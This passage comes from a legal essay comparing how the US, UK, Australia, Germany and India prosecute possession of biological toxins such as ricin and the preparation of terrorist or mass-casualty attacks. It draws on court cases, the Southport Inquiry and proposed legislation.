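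The exception for natural surroundings protects gardeners who grow castor plants for their leaves. The plant's beans naturally contain ricin, the toxin in most of the cases below. But section 175(a) has no such exception. A federal appeal court has held that people have fair warning that it is a crime under that section to possess the beans if they know how to extract the toxin and intend to kill with it. Since a gardener may own identical beans, a case of this kind rests almost entirely on evidence of intention.

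### Who must prove the purpose

Congress did not define "bona fide research" or require a degree, an employer or a laboratory, so an amateur can in principle do it in a garage. Guilt under section 175(a) depends on what he actually wanted the agent for. Under section 175(b), the test is whether a peaceful purpose would reasonably justify that agent, in that quantity, in those circumstances. A hobbyist who sincerely wants to study a deadly toxin in the family kitchen might therefore be innocent under section 175(a) but guilty under section 175(b).

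In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that the accused had no peaceful purpose, because that is part of the offence in both sections. The law firm Patterson Belknap explains in *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act* that a toxin counts as being for use as a weapon unless the person acquired it for research or another peaceful purpose. This has been the rule since 2001, when Congress changed the definition from one that only excluded peaceful purposes to one that includes every purpose that is not peaceful, so prosecutors don't have to show that the accused thought of the toxin as a weapon.

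This is more favourable to defendants than section 57 of the British Terrorism Act, under which suspicious circumstances can be enough to convict if the accused stays silent. The difference may be small in court, because a jury that has heard about ricin in a freezer will want an explanation, whatever the judge tells it about the burden of proof.

The government can also go to a civil court, under sections 176 and 177, to seize an agent or stop someone from preparing to make one. In those proceedings, the holder must prove a peaceful purpose as a defence. So it is easier for the state to take an agent away than to imprison its owner, which seems right, since a mistaken seizure harms a person much less than a mistaken conviction.

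A scientist who keeps a select agent without registration breaks section 175b(c), even if she is trying to cure the disease. Registration does not protect someone who intends to use the agent as a weapon. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist whose job at an Army laboratory gave him access to anthrax, was responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

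### A coffee can in the freezer

Around 2000, Jeff Levenderis made ricin at his home in Akron, Ohio, and put it in a coffee can in his freezer. It was still there in late 2010, when he fell ill and moved to a nursing home. He told Robert Coffman, an acquaintance who was looking after the house, what the can contained. They discussed how to dispose of the ricin and decided to contact the fire department. Coffman made inquiries in January 2011, and the FBI called him within half an hour.

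Levenderis told agents twice that the powder was ant poison, then came to their office with a lawyer and admitted that it was ricin. According to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Levenderis* (2015), he described an elaborate suicide plan in which he would set his house on fire, hang bottles of ricin in the doorways and put up signs to keep firefighters out. He had also thought of using the ricin to frighten a cousin away from the house, and the FBI learned that he had meant to poison his stepfather.

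A grand jury charged Levenderis under sections 175(a) and 175(b) and with two counts of lying to the FBI, and a jury convicted him on all counts. The trial judge then set aside the conviction under section 175(b), because it is a lesser version of the offense in section 175(a) and nobody should be convicted of both for the same conduct. Levenderis was sentenced to six years in prison.

On appeal he conceded that his purpose had not been peaceful but argued that his conduct was a local matter for the state of Ohio. He relied on *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had smeared chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of a friend who had a child with Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, whose wording is about as broad as section 175's. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not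 clearly meant to make a local assault a chemical weapons crime, and that an ordinary speaker of English would not call what she did chemical warfare.

The Sixth Circuit accepted that section 175 needs the same restrained reading, and considered what kind of substance Levenderis had and how he meant to use it. Ricin has no known antidote, and a government expert had testified that he had enough to kill at least 257 people if they inhaled it. The judges found the intended use harder to assess, but they decided that bottles of ricin in the doorways of a burning house could expose an unknown number of firefighters and neighbours, and upheld the conviction.

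An office worker who wants only to poison one colleague can cite *Bond* to argue that this is an ordinary attempted murder, whatever he puts in the coffee. That argument has done poorly in ricin cases. Cheng Le, a New Yorker who tried to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent, also raised it, and the Second Circuit, another federal appeal court, rejected it in *United States v. Le* (2018). Le never had any ricin, but he was still guilty of an attempt, like the man with the suitcase of snuff.

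It is troubling that the FBI found Levenderis's ricin only because he and Coffman were trying to get rid of it. He had kept it for about ten years without hurting anyone. He may have been a false positive, someone who would never have used it, or he might have used it if illness had not taken him out of the house. Section 175 has no equivalent of the German rule that spares people punishment for an attempt they voluntarily give up, so someone who regrets keeping a toxin has good reason to keep quiet about it. British police forces run surrenders at which people can hand in illegal guns without being arrested for possessing them at that moment. A similar offer for toxins would cost little, although Levenderis's two lies to the FBI might have lost him the benefit.

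### Registration, and the list that moved

The Department of Health and Human Services lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals or crops. Some, such as anthrax, are on both lists and are called "overlap" agents. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, pass safety and security inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The regulations exclude some weakened strains, and small amounts of toxins held by people such as researchers and doctors.

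A registration offence is simple to prove, but everything depends on the list, as the case of William Christopher Gibbs showed.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) describes the case of Gibbs. In January 2017 a police officer in Fannin County, Georgia, stopped him for running a stop sign, found seeds in his glove compartment, gave them back and let him go with a warning. About two weeks later Gibbs drove to hospital, afraid that he had got ricin on his skin while trying to make it. Officers searched his car with his consent and found a bottle whose contents tested positive for ricin. An anti-extremism organisation reported that he claimed to belong to a white supremacist group. Prosecutors charged him under section 175b(c) with possessing a select agent without registration.

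Gibbs's public defender noticed that section 175b no longer referred to the list that included ricin, an error everyone else had missed for more than a decade, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. In December 2004 Congress had updated the section to cover agents listed "in sections 73.4 and 73.5" of the health regulations. Three months later the health department rearranged those regulations, but nobody corrected the statute. The main list, including ricin, was now in section 73.3, while section 73.4 held only the overlap agents and section 73.5 held exemptions.

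Prosecutors called this a technical error, but Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge on 21 September 2018. He reasoned that the statute defined what a select agent "means", that a definition in that form is exhaustive, and that a toxin in section 73.3 was therefore not a select agent. He added that Gibbs might be guilty of a different offence under section 175(a), which would have required proof of his purpose. According to the Associated Press' *Judge rules North Georgia man's ricin possession didn't break law* (2018), Gibbs had by then been in jail for 20 months, and he stayed in custody in Fannin County on other charges.

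The ruling alarmed people outside Georgia. The emptywheel blog post *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist* (2018) pointed out that the whole main list had dropped out of section 175b along with ricin, and said that even smallpox possession could no longer be charged under it. That is correct, but smallpox has had its own offence, section 175c, since 2004. Anthrax remained covered by section 175b because it is an overlap agent.

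Judge Story also suggested that Congress might have left ricin out deliberately, perhaps because it thought that possessing it without registration was not serious enough for a federal crime. emptywheel found this infuriating, and it is hard to believe, since no legislator would choose to punish people for holding what a list of exemptions allowed. Still, the judge was right to dismiss the charge. People can only obey the law that Congress has enacted, and a court that repairs a criminal statute after the event is in effect inventing an offence for the defendant. The rule against such repairs matters most in possession cases, where the text of the ban may be the only thing that makes the conduct wrong.

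Congress then fixed the statute through Public Law 116-31, enacted on 25 July 2019. Section 175b now covers agents listed anywhere "under part 73" of the regulations, so the offence still applies if the department moves the list within that part. The Congressional Budget Office expected the change to add relatively few cases. According to FindLaw, Georgia also added ricin to its own list after Gibbs's arrest, but neither change could apply to what he had already done.

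Prosecutors may have relied too heavily on the easiest charge. Section 175(b) does not require the agent to be on a list, and a jury could well have found that no peaceful purpose justified having a bottle of ricin in a car.

### People the law bars in advance

The restricted-person offence in section 175b(a) depends on who the holder is. It applies to fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people committed to a mental institution by a court, and anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also covers people with a dishonourable discharge, members of terrorist organisations, and most nationals of countries that the US government has designated as supporters of terrorism. Someone under indictment for a serious crime is barred too, even though no court has found him guilty of it.

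This is prediction by category. A woman who spent a month in a psychiatric hospital at nineteen is barred from working with a listed pathogen at fifty, without anyone having to assess whether she is dangerous. Barring her clearly departs from the trust that Duff has in mind. The rule is easier to defend than a similar ban on something ordinary, because hardly anyone needs to handle plague bacteria and a person wrongly excluded usually just has to change jobs. It makes less difference than it seems to for people outside laboratories, since they may not hold a select agent without registration anyway. For them, restricted status mainly doubles the maximum sentence, from five years to ten.

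A federal grand jury has indicted Brandon Baxter, one of the five men convicted over the Ohio bridge plot, on two counts. One is under the "Prohibitions with Respect to Biological Weapons", and the other is for possessing a toxin as a restricted person (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He has not been tried, and his arraignment is due on 14 October 2026.

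The case began on 19 September, when a neighbour in East Cleveland reported gunshots. Officers found nobody shot, but police say Baxter came out of his flat with a knife, threatened officers and barricaded himself inside until sheriff's deputies forced him out. According to News 5 Cleveland, a police commander said Baxter told an officer at the hospital that he was making ricin in his refrigerator. The commander also said the material later tested positive.

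If a jury accepts that evidence, the restricted-person charge looks straightforward, because his conviction over the bridge makes him a restricted person. The other count may be harder. The published reports do not make clear whether it rests on section 175(a), which carries a possible life sentence, or on section 175(b). The commander also said Baxter had stated that he had been consuming the ricin himself. If the charge is under section 175(a), the jury may have to decide what he wanted the ricin for, and whether taking it himself counts as a peaceful purpose. WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) put his maximum sentence at 15 years, which doesn't match the statutory maximum for the restricted-person charge combined with a charge under either subsection.

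Steven Dettelbach, whose office prosecuted the bridge plot, thinks Baxter should not have been free. He told News 5 Cleveland, in *Former US Attorney 'not surprised' by East Cleveland man's ricin arrest*, that his prosecutors had asked for a sentence long enough that Baxter would still have been in prison at the time of the arrest. The judge imposed 117 months followed by supervision for life. The supervision did not uncover the suspected ricin, and the local police did not know who Baxter was until the standoff was over.

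Registration didn't reveal any of these men either. Gibbs went to hospital, Levenderis confided in an acquaintance, and Baxter came to police attention because of a call about something else. Licensing keeps track of people who apply for licences. It also lets police charge people who hold a substance without a licence, but only after somebody, often a friend, a doctor or a neighbour, has found it.

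### An artist and two plant scientists

On 11 May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, woke to find that his wife, Hope, had died. He called 911, and the responders noticed laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria, which Kurtz used in exhibitions about biotechnology. The FBI arrived the next day. Agents in protective suits searched the house and took his equipment, books and computers. Health officials found that Hope had died of heart failure and that nothing in the house endangered the public.

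A grand jury investigated possible offences under section 175, and Kurtz's defenders feared that section 175(b) could apply to an artist who grew bacteria at home. But the bacteria were harmless species that schools use, so a peaceful purpose was easy to see. The indictment instead alleged mail and wire fraud. Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered $256 worth of cultures from a supplier that did not sell to private individuals and passed them on to Kurtz. Each fraud count carried up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under section 175(b).

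In April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment against Kurtz because the facts it alleged did not amount to fraud. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The exception for peaceful purposes worked in the sense that Kurtz was not convicted of a biological weapons offence. But it took four years and a great deal of donated money to clear him, and prosecutors pursued a paperwork charge after the laboratory results should have ended the suspicion.

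In June 2025, prosecutors in Michigan accused Yunqing Jian, a Chinese researcher at the University of Michigan, and her boyfriend, Zunyong Liu, of smuggling the fungus *Fusarium graminearum* into the United States. The fungus causes a disease of wheat, barley and other cereals, and the prosecutors described it as a potential weapon for agricultural terrorism. Customs officers at Detroit airport had found samples in Liu's bag in July 2024. Prosecutors said that he at first denied knowing about them, then admitted that he wanted to study the fungus at Jian's laboratory.

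The charges were more modest: conspiracy, smuggling, false statements and visa fraud. The fungus is a biological agent in the broad statutory sense, since it causes disease in plants, but it is already common in American fields and is not on the select agent list. To use section 175(a) or (b), prosecutors would have had to address an obvious research purpose. Jian pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and making false statements. The judge sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail, and she was to be deported. Liu had returned to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, so the charges against him remain allegations.

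Unlike Kurtz, Jian was guilty of a crime. It makes sense to require a permit to import plant pathogens, because a foreign strain might be more damaging than the local ones, and a fungus can escape even if the researcher means no harm. But her sentence fits a scientist who evaded a permit rule much better than it fits a terrorist, and most people will probably remember the word "terrorism" from the announcement.

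### Britain and India

Section 1 of the UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974, which follows the Convention closely, makes it an offence to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain an agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The maximum sentence is life. The Act has no lesser offence for someone who cannot justify what they have but means no harm, so an English judge has to take the lack of harmful intent into account in the sentence. The Attorney General must consent to a prosecution in England. In 2001 Parliament added an offence of transferring an agent to someone likely to misuse it, if the supplier knows or has reason to believe this.

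In October 2024 prosecutors charged Axel Rudakubana under section 1. He had murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport that July, and police had found ricin in his home after the murders. Nothing suggests that he had used it on anyone. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and the judge gave him 12 years for the ricin alongside a life sentence for the killings. The law was strict enough for police to stop him while he was making the ricin, if anyone had known about it.

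Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 is the British counterpart to American registration. The occupier of any premises must notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using a pathogen or toxin listed in Schedule 5 there. The police can require the occupier to name the people with access and to improve security, and the Home Secretary can direct the occupier to keep a particular person out, subject to appeal. An occupier who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces up to five years in prison.

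Ministers can amend the British list, but it is part of the Act itself, so an accident like the one that freed Gibbs would be less likely. Britain has no equivalent of the American categories of restricted persons, so officials must consider each individual. This is fairer to the woman who was once in a psychiatric hospital, but it relies on officials having accurate information and using it well.

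Some countries prosecute the same conduct mainly as terrorism. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped a car at a toll plaza and found three guns and materials they linked to ricin. In May 2026 the National Investigation Agency charged a doctor from Hyderabad, Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, and two younger men with taking part in an Islamic State plot to poison people in public places. According to The Indian Express (2026), the agency alleges that Mohiuddin had turned his home into a secret laboratory, and that the others scouted locations, handled money and weapons, and swore allegiance. The three have yet to be tried.

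The charges are under India's main terrorism statute and its Arms Act. India also has a 2005 law against weapons of mass destruction, which covers biological weapons, but the agency did not mention it in its announcement. If the evidence is as described, the choice makes sense, because a terrorism charge can cover the recruiting, the guns and the money, so the case need not depend on how far the doctor had got with the toxin. Prosecutors can also use it against the two men who are not alleged to have made anything. An American prosecutor could charge those two under the conspiracy wording of section 175(a), but would have to prove that they had agreed on the ricin itself.

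### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

All these laws assume that someone keeps a dangerous agent in a laboratory or a freezer. Customers can now also send a DNA sequence to a company over the internet and receive the physical DNA by post. American regulations treat certain genetic material from select agents as a select agent itself, so a buyer can break section 175b by ordering DNA. The seller is in the best position to notice such an order.

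A company that screens its DNA orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and may refuse the order or tell the authorities. This is much like the register Mill proposed for the sale of poisons.

In the United States, the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and many of the largest companies screen. In 2024 the White House published a framework that would have required scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and to make it enforceable, so that institutions that broke the rules could lose research funding. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version.

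Rules of this kind apply only to buyers who take public money. An office worker planning a murder can look for a company that doesn't screen orders. Several bills would close that gap by regulating sellers. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced in 2023, would have had the health department require screening, but Congress did not pass it. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Department of Commerce write mandatory rules. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission included binding duties for sellers in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025.

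Compulsory screening is easier to justify than most possession offences, because it delays honest customers only slightly and puts nobody in prison for what they might do. Companies have to pay for the checks and may lose business to competitors who skip them, so there is reason to make the rule bind every seller. Small laboratories and amateurs could still suffer, because a company may find it easier to turn away a customer without a university address than to find out whether her research is legitimate.

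## Offences of preparing terrorism or mass killing

Laws on guns, poisons and pathogens let the police act early because the thing itself is dangerous. Someone who plans to drive a van into a crowd, or to attack a school with a kitchen knife, may own nothing the law restricts. If he plans alone there is no conspiracy, and in England he commits no attempt until his acts are more than merely preparatory. In 2006 Parliament created an offence that can cover any act of preparing for terrorism. It does not cover people who want to kill a crowd but have no political or religious cause, and ministers have promised since 2025 to close that gap.

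### Any conduct at all

Parliament passed the Terrorism Act 2006 after the London bombings of July 2005. Under section 5, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, is guilty of an offence if he engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The conduct can be as lawful and ordinary as booking a flight, buying walking boots or checking when a museum is busiest, provided the defendant does it to carry out the intention. He need not have picked a target, because section 5 also covers preparing for terrorism in general. It has no reverse burden, so the prosecution must prove both the conduct and the intention beyond reasonable doubt. But the conduct is usually so easy to prove that a contested trial is mostly about the intention.

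The main limit on the offence is the definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000. The person must have in mind something such as serious violence, serious damage to property or a serious risk to public health. He must mean to influence a government or intimidate the public, unless he plans to use guns or explosives. In every case, he must be acting to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Section 5 therefore does not cover an office worker who wants to poison a colleague out of jealousy, however carefully he prepares.

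The definition also covers violence against any government in the world. In *R v Gul* (2013) the UK Supreme Court held that attacks by insurgents on soldiers in a civil war can be terrorism, but worried about how much discretion this left to prosecutors. Daniel Burke, a former British soldier, had fought Islamic State alongside a Kurdish militia that British aircraft were supporting. Prosecutors charged him under section 5, and he spent months in custody before they dropped the case in 2020.

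Judges reserve the longest sentences for people who came close to causing deaths. In *R v Kahar* (2016) the Court of Appeal described six levels of seriousness. Someone well advanced towards mass murder can expect life with a minimum term of decades, while someone at the lowest level might serve a couple of years. Since 2021 an adult whose plan was likely to cause several deaths has usually faced at least 14 years in prison. Robinson and Darley's respondents might have accepted this scale, but they would probably have thought 14 years too long for someone who had only scouted a target.

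### Proving what someone meant to do

In July 2017 Jack Renshaw, a supporter of the banned neo-Nazi group National Action, told friends in a pub in Warrington that he was going to kill his local MP, Rosie Cooper. He had already bought a machete. One of the friends, who had grown disillusioned with the group, warned the campaigning organisation Hope not Hate, and the police arrested Renshaw before he went near her. He pleaded guilty under section 5, and the judge sentenced him to life with a minimum of 20 years.

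Buying a machete is poor evidence of terrorist intent on its own. Renshaw's statement in the pub showed that he bought his to prepare for terrorism, and prosecutors in other cases have relied on similar evidence of intent, such as diaries, farewell letters, search histories and messages to people the suspect trusted. Section 5 differs from the Model Penal Code's test for attempts, under which the conduct itself must strongly corroborate the purpose. An English jury may therefore convict a defendant of preparing terrorism even if the conduct would look innocent without evidence of the defendant's intent.

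Undercover officers often supply the missing evidence of intent. Naa'imur Rahman told undercover officers he had met online that he wanted to attack Downing Street and kill Theresa May, then the prime minister. Police arrested him in November 2017, just after one of the officers had handed him fake bombs. A jury convicted him, and he is serving life with a minimum of 30 years. The recordings left little doubt about what he wanted by the end. As with the Ohio bridge plot, they are weaker evidence of what he would have done without the officers.

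Juries sometimes refuse to infer the intention. Erol Incedal, a London law student, had a bomb-making manual on a memory card hidden in his phone case. One jury convicted him of possessing it under section 58, the offence of having information useful to a terrorist, but could not agree on whether he was preparing an attack. In 2015 a second jury acquitted him of preparing an attack, after a trial held largely in secret. He received three and a half years in prison for the manual. In such cases section 58 is a fallback for prosecutors who can prove possession but not intention.

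Convictions under section 5 are uncommon. The BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier* (July 2025) reported that dozens of suspects had been jailed for the offence, so mass use against harmless people is unlikely.

Prosecutors can also charge the offence after an alleged attack. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Joshua Kerry, already accused of murdering the former minister Ann Widdecombe, had been charged with preparing acts of terrorism between May 2024 and July 2026 (*Man accused of ex-minister murder charged with preparing terrorist acts*, The Straits Times, 2026). Police said the charge related in part to Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. Kerry has not been tried on either charge.

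### Lodhi's price list

Section 101.6 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it a crime to do "any act in preparation for, or planning, a terrorist act". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and the prosecution need not show that the person had a specific attack in mind.

Faheem Lodhi, a Sydney architect, was the first person an Australian jury convicted of preparing for a terrorist act. In 2003 he had used a false name to ask a chemical company for a price list of materials that could be used to make explosives. On another count, the jury found that he had bought maps of the electricity grid in connection with preparations for an attack. He had also kept handwritten notes in Urdu on making explosives and poisons. He never bought any chemicals, and the prosecution could not say for certain what he planned to blow up. In 2006 the judge sentenced him to 20 years, with at least 15 to serve.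 The longest of his sentences was for asking for the price list.

Lodhi had argued before trial that the charges were too vague because they did not identify a particular attack. In *Lodhi v The Queen* (2006) the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal rejected the argument. Chief Justice James Spigelman wrote that Parliament had clearly meant to reach people who had not yet decided precisely what they would do. He said Parliament had judged, as a matter of policy, that preventing terrorism requires criminal responsibility to begin earlier than usual, well before there is even an agreement on a particular crime.

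The offence can cover someone who has not settled on a plan, and such a person may also not have fully decided to act. In Lodhi's case, the false names and the notes both suggested that he intended to act, and the appeal court later upheld the verdicts. In another case, a less cautious jury could treat a vague plan as a minor detail when it was really a sign that the defendant doubted whether to go ahead.

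### Germany's firm decision

German legislators added section 89a to the Penal Code in 2009, after long argument over whether the constitution allowed it. It punishes preparing a serious violent act that endangers the state, defined as a killing or hostage-taking intended and suited to damage the security of a state or to undermine Germany's constitutional principles. The sentence is between six months and ten years. Unlike section 5, it applies only to listed kinds of preparation, such as training with weapons, making or obtaining explosives and, since 2015, leaving the country for that training.

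The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for criminal cases, considered section 89a in 2014 in a case that began with an explosion in a man's flat. The judges upheld the section but read it narrowly. Most German crimes require only conditional intent, which means the person recognised that a result was possible and accepted it. The court held that section 89a applies only if the person has already *firmly decided* to commit the planned attack, though he need not have settled its time and place. It based this requirement on proportionality. Because the outward conduct may look harmless and be far from causing any harm, the state needs the person's firm resolve to justify punishing him.

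The requirement has made a difference in practice. Franco A., a German army officer, had registered as a Syrian refugee under a false identity, hidden a loaded pistol in a toilet at Vienna airport and made notes about public figures. A Frankfurt court at first declined to try him under section 89a because it was not persuaded that he had probably made a firm decision to attack. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed in 2019 and ordered a trial, and in 2022 the Frankfurt judges convicted him and sentenced him to five and a half years. Professional judges disagreed about his resolve on much the same evidence, so lay jurors would probably find the question difficult too.

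Section 89a also lets a court reduce the sentence or impose none if the person voluntarily gives up and removes the danger he has created. Neither section 5 nor the English law of attempts has such a rule. The lack matters more with preparation than with attempts, because the person has far more time to change his mind.

### Material support in the United States

Congress has not created a general offence of preparing terrorism. Federal prosecutors rely mainly on two offences of giving *material support*, a term that covers money, lodging, training, expert advice, weapons, false documents, transport and people, but not medicine or religious materials.

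Section 2339A of the federal criminal code, enacted in 1994, makes it a crime to provide support knowing or intending that somebody will use it to prepare or carry out any of a long list of violent crimes. The list includes the biological weapons offence in section 175, so a supplier who provides laboratory equipment for what he knows is a ricin attack could face up to 15 years in prison, even if nobody makes any ricin. Congress added section 2339B in 1996 to cover support for foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist organisations, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Under either section, the maximum rises to life if somebody dies as a result.

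Section 2339B has a much weaker mental requirement than section 5. The accused must know that the government has designated the group as a terrorist organization or that it engages in terrorism, but he need not intend to help with violence. The "personnel" he provides can be himself, so a man who boards a plane to join Islamic State can be guilty of attempting to provide material support, whatever he planned to do there.

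In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court considered how far the ban on supporting designated terrorist groups extends. The plaintiffs, American organisations and individuals including a retired judge, wanted to teach members of the Kurdish group PKK to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations for relief. They also wanted to work on political advocacy for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka. Both the PKK and the Tamil Tigers were designated groups. The plaintiffs argued that punishing them for these activities would violate their freedom of speech unless the government proved that they intended to further terrorism.

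The Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and gives the group legitimacy, and that a group could use negotiations to buy time to rearm. He deferred to the judgement of Congress and the executive on such questions. Independent advocacy remained lawful, because the statute covers only support given to a group, in coordination with it or under its direction. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the government had offered little evidence that teaching people to petition the UN would help anyone kill. He would have required proof that the accused knew or intended that his help would further the group's terrorist acts.

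Breyer's reading would have brought section 2339B closer to the British offence, which depends on what the person intends. The American test depends on whom he helps. It is easier to prove and requires less guesswork about private thoughts, but it can criminalise help from somebody who wants a war to end. It also does little about a lone planner with no link to a designated group. Unless he has broken a weapons law or made a threat, federal prosecutors usually have to show that he took a substantial step towards the attack.

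| Law | Conduct | What the prosecution must prove about the person's mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 5 | Any preparation | He intended to commit terrorism or help someone commit it | Life |
| Australia, section 101.6 | Any act in preparation for, or planning, a terrorist act | Depends on the Criminal Code's general rules, as the section itself doesn't mention intention | Life |
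| Germany, section 89a | Listed acts, such as weapons training or obtaining explosives | He had firmly decided on a killing or hostage-taking that would endanger a state | 10 years |
| US, section 2339A | Providing support | He knew or intended that it would be used for a listed crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| US, section 2339B | Providing support, including oneself, to a designated group | He knew what kind of group it was | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

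### Planning a massacre without a cause

That evening in the Warrington pub, Renshaw also said that after killing the MP he meant to kill a police officer who was investigating him for child sex offences. He faced a maximum of life under section 5 for the plan against the MP. He pleaded guilty to making a threat to kill the officer, which carries a maximum of ten years. If he had told no one about this second plan, it might not have been an offence, because his motive was a personal grudge.

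The same difference applies to people who plan to kill many strangers. In 2018 a jury convicted two boys from Northallerton of conspiring to murder pupils and teachers at their school. They had no political cause, but they could be convicted of conspiracy because they had agreed on the plan together. Kyle Davies, a Gloucester teenager, had written about a massacre and ordered a pistol and ammunition online. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to 16 years for trying to possess them with intent to endanger life. If either Northallerton boy had planned alone, or if the police had found Davies's notes before he ordered the gun, it is hard to see what serious charge prosecutors could have brought.

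Axel Rudakubana, who committed the Southport murders in July 2024, had a long-standing obsession with violence, but investigators found no ideology behind the murders. After the attack, the government asked Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, whether the definition of terrorism should change. In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025), Hall advised against changing it because it was already wide. He recommended that ministers consider a separate offence, adapted from terrorism legislation and with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, for planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist purpose.

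Hall's choice of a new offence is sound because it can leave the definition of terrorism unchanged. If Parliament dropped the need for a cause from that definition, it would change much more than section 5. The power to hold a terrorism suspect for up to 14 days without charge depends on the same definition, as do the offences of possessing information and encouraging terrorism. Hall feared that such a change would lead to the prosecution of people whom nobody would think of as terrorists.

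Ministers have tended to overstate the gap. Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told Parliament in a statement published by the Home Office as *The Southport Inquiry* (2026) that for someone planning an attack without an underlying ideology "there is no crime on the statute book". The BBC reported that if police had found Rudakubana researching a target, they could not have charged him with a serious offence. But if they had searched his home, they would have found the ricin and an al-Qaeda training manual, which he later pleaded guilty to possessing under section 58. The better example of the gap is Nicholas Prosper, whom the BBC also mentions. He was planning to shoot children at a school when he murdered his mother, brother and sister in September 2024. He committed a crime when he bought a shotgun with a forged certificate, but before that he could have planned the attack for months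 without committing one.

The gap has also narrowed since Hall wrote. Once section 28 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is in force, it will cover a would-be attacker who has a suitable knife, though the maximum sentence will be far below life imprisonment. The earlier stage of writing the plan, choosing the place and counting the exits remains uncovered.

### What the Southport Inquiry found

Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, published the first report of the Southport Inquiry on 13 April 2026. According to *Southport* (Arrowsmith, 2026), the report found that the three deaths "could and should" have been prevented if the agencies involved and the killer's parents had acted. Police had answered five calls to the killer's home and had dealt with him when he had a knife in public. A court had convicted him of a violent assault. Schools and others had referred him three times to Prevent,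 the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism.

The Home Secretary said that Prevent officers should have passed his case to a panel that would have assessed the risk. They did not, because he had no fixed ideology, although the guidance at the time did not require one. His lack of a cause therefore counted in his favour both with Prevent, where it should not have, and in the criminal law.

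Fulford's most important conclusion was that no organisation took responsibility for the risk. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) lists four further failings: poor sharing of information, excusing the attacker's behaviour because of his autism, failing to look into what he did online, and his parents' conduct. None of these was a gap in the criminal law. A new offence of planning would have helped only if somebody had first searched his room or his devices, and a search of his room would have found the ricin anyway.

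The offence could still be useful, because the next person may have no ricin. It could also give officers grounds for a search warrant, so a report that a classmate is planning a massacre might lead to more than a welfare visit. But it is wrong to think the offence alone would have saved the girls killed in Southport.

Rudakubana had bought castor beans online. Following one of the Inquiry's recommendations, the government has proposed adding them to the list of regulated poisons, which would make it a crime to sell them to a member of the public without a licence, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprinted the announcement. This measure would not require proof of intention.

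### A promise without a text

Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, told the BBC in July 2025 that the new offence would be similar to section 5. In January 2026 a justice minister, Alex Davies-Jones, told Parliament that the government "accepts and strongly supports" Hall's recommendation, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Terrorism* (2026). Mahmood promised in April to legislate as soon as there was parliamentary time. In May the government included the offence in a planned National Security Bill, which the Prime Minister's Office described in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026).

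The government doesn't seem to have published any wording for this offence yet. The UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), which had its first reading in June, has a very similar name, but its stated purpose is to deal with bodies involved in threats from foreign powers, so objections to it don't apply to this offence. In July, the Home Office's response listed the legislation for this offence among changes the government "has delivered", but the Home Secretary wrote "we will legislate" in the foreword to the same document, which is more accurate.

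The Prime Minister's Office described an offence for "a lone individual" who takes steps to prepare a mass casualty attack without an ideological motive, in cases that conspiracy, attempt and terrorism laws don't cover. It promised safeguards so that the offence would catch "only those who pose a genuine risk to the public", but any offence of preparation will also catch some people who pose no such risk.

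Ministers also intend to legislate before the Inquiry gives its final advice. Its second phase began on 8 July 2026 and will examine, among other things, how effective current laws are, according to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026). Fulford is due to report in spring 2027. Some urgency is understandable, but an offence that can carry a life sentence is difficult to narrow once Parliament has passed it, and nobody has suggested that police are delaying particular arrests while they wait for the new offence.

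### Drafting it

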